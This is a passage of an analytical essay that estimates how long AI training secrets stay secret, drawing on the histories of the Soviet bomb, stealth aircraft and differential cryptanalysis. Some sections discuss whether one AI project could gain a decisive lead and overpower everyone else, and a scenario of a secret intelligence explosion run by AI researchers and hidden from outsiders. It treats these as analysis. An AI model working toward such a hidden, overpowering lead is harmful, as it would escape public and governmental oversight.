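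Brow's index of national power does no better as a predictor. He concluded that a state with a much lower score will always give up the technological edge. But the Soviet Union scored only 0.12 in 1946, compared with 0.38 for the United States at the end of the war, and it had the bomb by 1949. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had the higher score but built no stealth aircraft.

Integration probably helps decide who gains from a technology, but that is a different question from how long a rival needs to copy it. Brow also pointed out that all his cases were physical. He suggested that money and industry matter much less in cyber conflict, where ideas spread almost instantly. AI falls in between, because a training method can spread as easily as software, but using it to build a leading model takes enormous data centres.

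### Could a short lead be decisive?

In 2019 AI safety researchers debated whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else, even if many projects were advancing together. The argument that it could relied on the assumption that AI would make the world change 10 to 100 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 times the speed, a three-year lead would equal 30 years of industrial-era progress, and at 100 times, a lead of less than four months would. Armed forces with weapons 30 years newer than their opponents' have often won easily.

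Supporters of this argument didn't expect leaks to speed up as much as research, because leaks depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still finished its bomb four years after the United States. A project could therefore keep its discoveries secret long enough to build a large lead. Since it could also use everything others published, it wouldn't need to out-invent the rest of the world.

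Critics replied that companies that sell their innovations should soon outgrow a project that hoards its own, because they earn money for more computers and can buy what other companies have invented. Supporters answered that a company can sell the use of an AI system without revealing how it works, as search engines do, and that a government could fund a secret project through taxes. Another critic doubted that even a 30-year lead would always be enough, noting that the United States had far newer weapons than its opponents in Afghanistan and still suffered a political defeat.

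The argument's main proponent later found a mistake in it and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In the revised view, a decisive lead is still possible, but it becomes harder for any one project to get far ahead as more projects share in the progress.

For example, suppose a project makes 5% of the world's discoveries and keeps them all secret, while everyone else publishes. After three years it is ahead by 5% of three years' progress, or about eight weeks' worth. If progress is ten times as fast as usual, that lead equals a year and a half of progress at the usual rate, far short of 30 years. To get 30 years ahead in those three years, the project would have to make every discovery itself.

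A lead might still grow if the money it brings in funds further advances. RAND has modelled two economies competing to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. It tracked the gaps between them in technology, use and hardware to find out when economic feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting one.

A short lead, or the early loss of a lead, can also matter without being decisive. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that Stalin was more willing to support North Korea's 1950 invasion of the South because he expected the Soviet bomb to deter the Americans. If spies sped up the Soviet bomb by even two years, they may have affected whether and when the Korean War began.

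### Two readings of how secrets escape

According to the same 2021 essay, how much a stolen AI secret would help a rival depends on the scaling hypothesis, the view that developers can reach extremely powerful AI just by making existing kinds of model much larger. If that view is right, AI may have no secret as useful to steal as the plutonium bomb design that spies gave the Soviet Union, because rivals already have the basic idea and lack only the computers. If progress depends instead on a few abstract insights, a spy could pass on something decisive in a few pages.

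Later evidence partly supports each possibility. Mertens and colleagues found that compute mattered most among the best models, which fits the scaling hypothesis, but o1 improved largely because of a new way of training. Even believers in scaling concede that repeating a large training run takes a lot of tweaking, and a spy could report on the tweaks too.

The essay argues that spies probably could not steal research taste, the judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Researchers acquire it by working with experienced colleagues for years, much as weapon designers did. That was a good argument in 2021, but by October 2026 the best AI model was choosing experiments more efficiently than human experts. A follower that can rent such a model gets some of this judgement without hiring or spying on anyone.

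In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects that if governments restricted AI breakthroughs as they restrict nuclear secrets, the controls would soon fail and would cost too much, except perhaps in a few very dangerous areas. Caputo's main example is DeepSeek's R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 within months even though outsiders had little information about how o1 worked.

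One case is too little evidence for that conclusion, and copying was unusually easy for DeepSeek because it could use o1 and already had a suitable training method. The case is good evidence about techniques that a leader announces and sells, but not about those it keeps entirely secret. Differential cryptanalysis was also a compact idea that needed no factory, yet it stayed out of public view for about sixteen years. A comparable AI idea would probably not stay secret as long, because far more people are now looking for better ways to train models than were looking for ways to break ciphers in 1974.

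By contrast, the Situational Awareness chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that China has a clear path to being competitive in superintelligence unless American AI laboratories drastically improve their security. Better security would achieve much less if rivals would soon discover the same techniques anyway.

The disagreement is over whether leaks or independent discoveries usually end a secret first. Suppose that rediscovery by rivals and a leak would each take a year on average, and that either could happen at any time. The secret then lasts six months on average, and perfect security would extend that only to a year. If rediscovery would take ten years instead, the secret lasts about 11 months with leaks and ten years without them. So Brow's claim that security adds little may be right for some technologies and badly wrong for others.

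### What decides how long an AI secret lasts

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with 20 experts on AI and security, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. It defines an insight as any technique or design know-how that materially improves an AI system. Five of the properties it describes are particularly useful for estimating how long an insight will stay secret, and each has a parallel in older technologies.

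| Property | Question | Older parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much would someone have to pass on? | Britain's tip to the French bomb designers was brief and had no drawings, but more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 |
| Access | How many people need it for their work? | IBM's reasons for the design of DES stayed with its own team and the NSA |
| Observability | Can outsiders work it out from the product? | Anyone who found chaff on the ground could understand it |
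| Transferability | Does it also work in other systems? | Differential cryptanalysis worked against many ciphers |
| Shelf life | How long will it stay useful, and how soon will someone else find it? | The F-117's flat facets were out of date by the time Russia and China had pieces to study |

Transferability gives more rivals a reason to copy an insight, though it doesn't make copying easier. Observability can change suddenly, because a secret that outsiders couldn't detect inside a company may become obvious once the company sells a product based on it.

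Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. Experts at the workshop noted that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough to explain in a casual conversation. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an insight is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it. A stolen insight takes more effort to use than a stolen model, which works immediately, but it can improve every model its new owner builds.

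How long a secret lasts is separate from how big a lead it gives. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models by about two thirds a year. Developers of leading models have also increased their training compute about fivefold each year. Together, these trends are equivalent to a fifteenfold increase in compute every year. At that rate, a secret that halves the compute a model needs gives its owner a lead of about three months, and one that cuts it by 90% gives a lead of about ten months. The owner keeps that lead for as long as the technique stays secret and useful.

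### Where AI differs from bombs and aircraft

The Soviet Union had to build new plants before it could make a bomb, but an AI developer that learns of a better training method may be able to try it on computers it already has, since the same chips can run many methods. This can cut the lag from years to about the length of a training run. A developer without enough chips is more like the Soviet Union, and its lag may depend mostly on how quickly it can buy or make them.

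Better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips, just as knowledge of the plutonium route let the Soviet Union use poor uranium ore. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* therefore suggests that restrictions on chips and secrecy about methods could reinforce each other. By the same logic, a leak of methods would make the chip restrictions less effective.

Many AI ideas are small, which should also shorten the lag. French bomb designers had a short note containing the right idea for five months without recognising it, partly because they had no quick way to test it. An AI developer can often test a tip on a small model within days, so the developer has less need to trust the source. But some techniques work well only in large models, where testing is expensive. Even a full description can be hard to put into practice, as Epoch AI found when it gave Fable 5 a paper on a better training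 method.

Staff move more freely in AI than in weapons work. A Los Alamos physicist could help the Soviet bomb project only by spying or defecting, and fewer than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees were Soviet spies. An AI researcher can take a job with a competitor. The researcher's contract may forbid sharing trade secrets, but the new employer still gains their skill and judgement. This probably shortens lags between companies in the same city more than lags between the United States and China. Experienced people also aren't enough if the follower still has to build the plants, as Britain's bomb programme showed.

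Rivals can also distil a released model. This shortens the lag in performance but not necessarily the life of the secret, because a follower can match the product without knowing how the leader built it. Distillation also gives leaders a reason to keep their best models private, which would lengthen both the lag and the life of the secret.

Private models may become easier to hide. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* (2025) considers a period in which AI systems do AI research and improve so quickly that they overtake humans in every important field. A company could replace many of its researchers with AI workers, which can't leave, and it could store and read every message they send. Only a few people would then need to know the whole project.

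The essay considers a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely but plausible, and lists several objections:

- The company might need customers in order to train its best models.
- Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out.
- Employees might talk.
- Satellites can photograph large data centres.
- Investors want to see users and revenue.

Most of these objections concern whether a project's existence can be kept secret. A satellite picture may show that a company is doing something big, but not how it trains its models. The training method could therefore stay secret after rivals learn of the project.

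AI systems that do research would also help followers search for the same techniques. Whether they lengthen or shorten the lag depends mainly on how good the follower's AI is compared with the leader's. If everyone can rent the best models, secrets should not last as long. If the leader keeps a much better system to itself, each discovery may help it make the next one before anyone catches up.

### Four months at ten times the speed

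The same lag can matter more if AI speeds up progress. Suppose a follower is four months behind, the average gap for open-weight models in early 2026, and AI then makes the leader's progress ten times as fast. If the follower still matches each advance four months later, the leader will be ahead by 40 months of progress at the old rate. Their models, which are fairly similar today, would then be very different.

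That result assumes that the follower eventually moves as fast as the leader but always learns of the leader's advances late. The table compares this case with two others, one year after the leader speeds up.

| What happens to the follower | How long ago the leader was at the follower's level | Gap in months of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| It does everything ten times as fast | 12 days | 4 |
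| It matches each advance four months later | 4 months | 40 |
| It doesn't speed up at all | About 11 months | 112 |

In the last row, the follower would need more than nine years at its own rate to reach the leader's current level, even though it looks less than a year behind.

For the lag to stay at four months, something must delay the follower without delaying the leader. Slow leaks would do this, because a follower that learns new methods mainly by hiring people may hear of each one months late, however fast its own AI works. Three-month training runs wouldn't, because if each advance needed one, the leader couldn't move ten times as fast either. The 40-month forecast therefore depends on the lag staying at four months, and the historical lags can't show whether it will, because no earlier technology sped up research on itself this much.

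### The secrets missing from the record

All these comparisons rely on secrets that historians know about, and those aren't a fair sample. Suppose ten organisations each start keeping a secret in the same year. Twenty years later, rivals have copied four of the secrets after two years each and two more after ten years each. The other four are still safe. A historian who averages only the six copied secrets gets a lag of 4.7 years. But six of the ten secrets lasted at least ten years, and even if rivals copy the last four the next day, the average for all ten is 10.8 years.

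A historian can allow for those four survivors, as medical researchers allow for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, but not for secrets that nobody outside the organisation has heard of. If five secrets of that kind also lasted the full twenty years, then nine of the fifteen did, but the historian would have no way to know it.

This makes it hard to say even whether governments or companies keep secrets better. *Has government or industry had greater past success in maintaining really powerful*, an online discussion of technological secrets, includes the judgement that governments do much better, held with no more than 80% confidence in the absence of hard data. The public record can't settle the question, because it contains the secrets that governments lost or chose to release, and their greatest successes would be missing.

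Other gaps in the record have the opposite effect and make secrets look safer than they are. Some secrets last only because nobody wants them, so counting those would overstate how long valuable secrets last. Some lags also look longer than they were because the follower kept its own success secret.

Copies of algorithms probably go undetected more often than copies of bombs. In early September 1949, an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet test, so the United States learned within weeks that its nuclear monopoly was over. An AI developer that rediscovers a rival's training technique can use it without leaving such a trace, so the rival may keep guarding a technique that several competitors already have.
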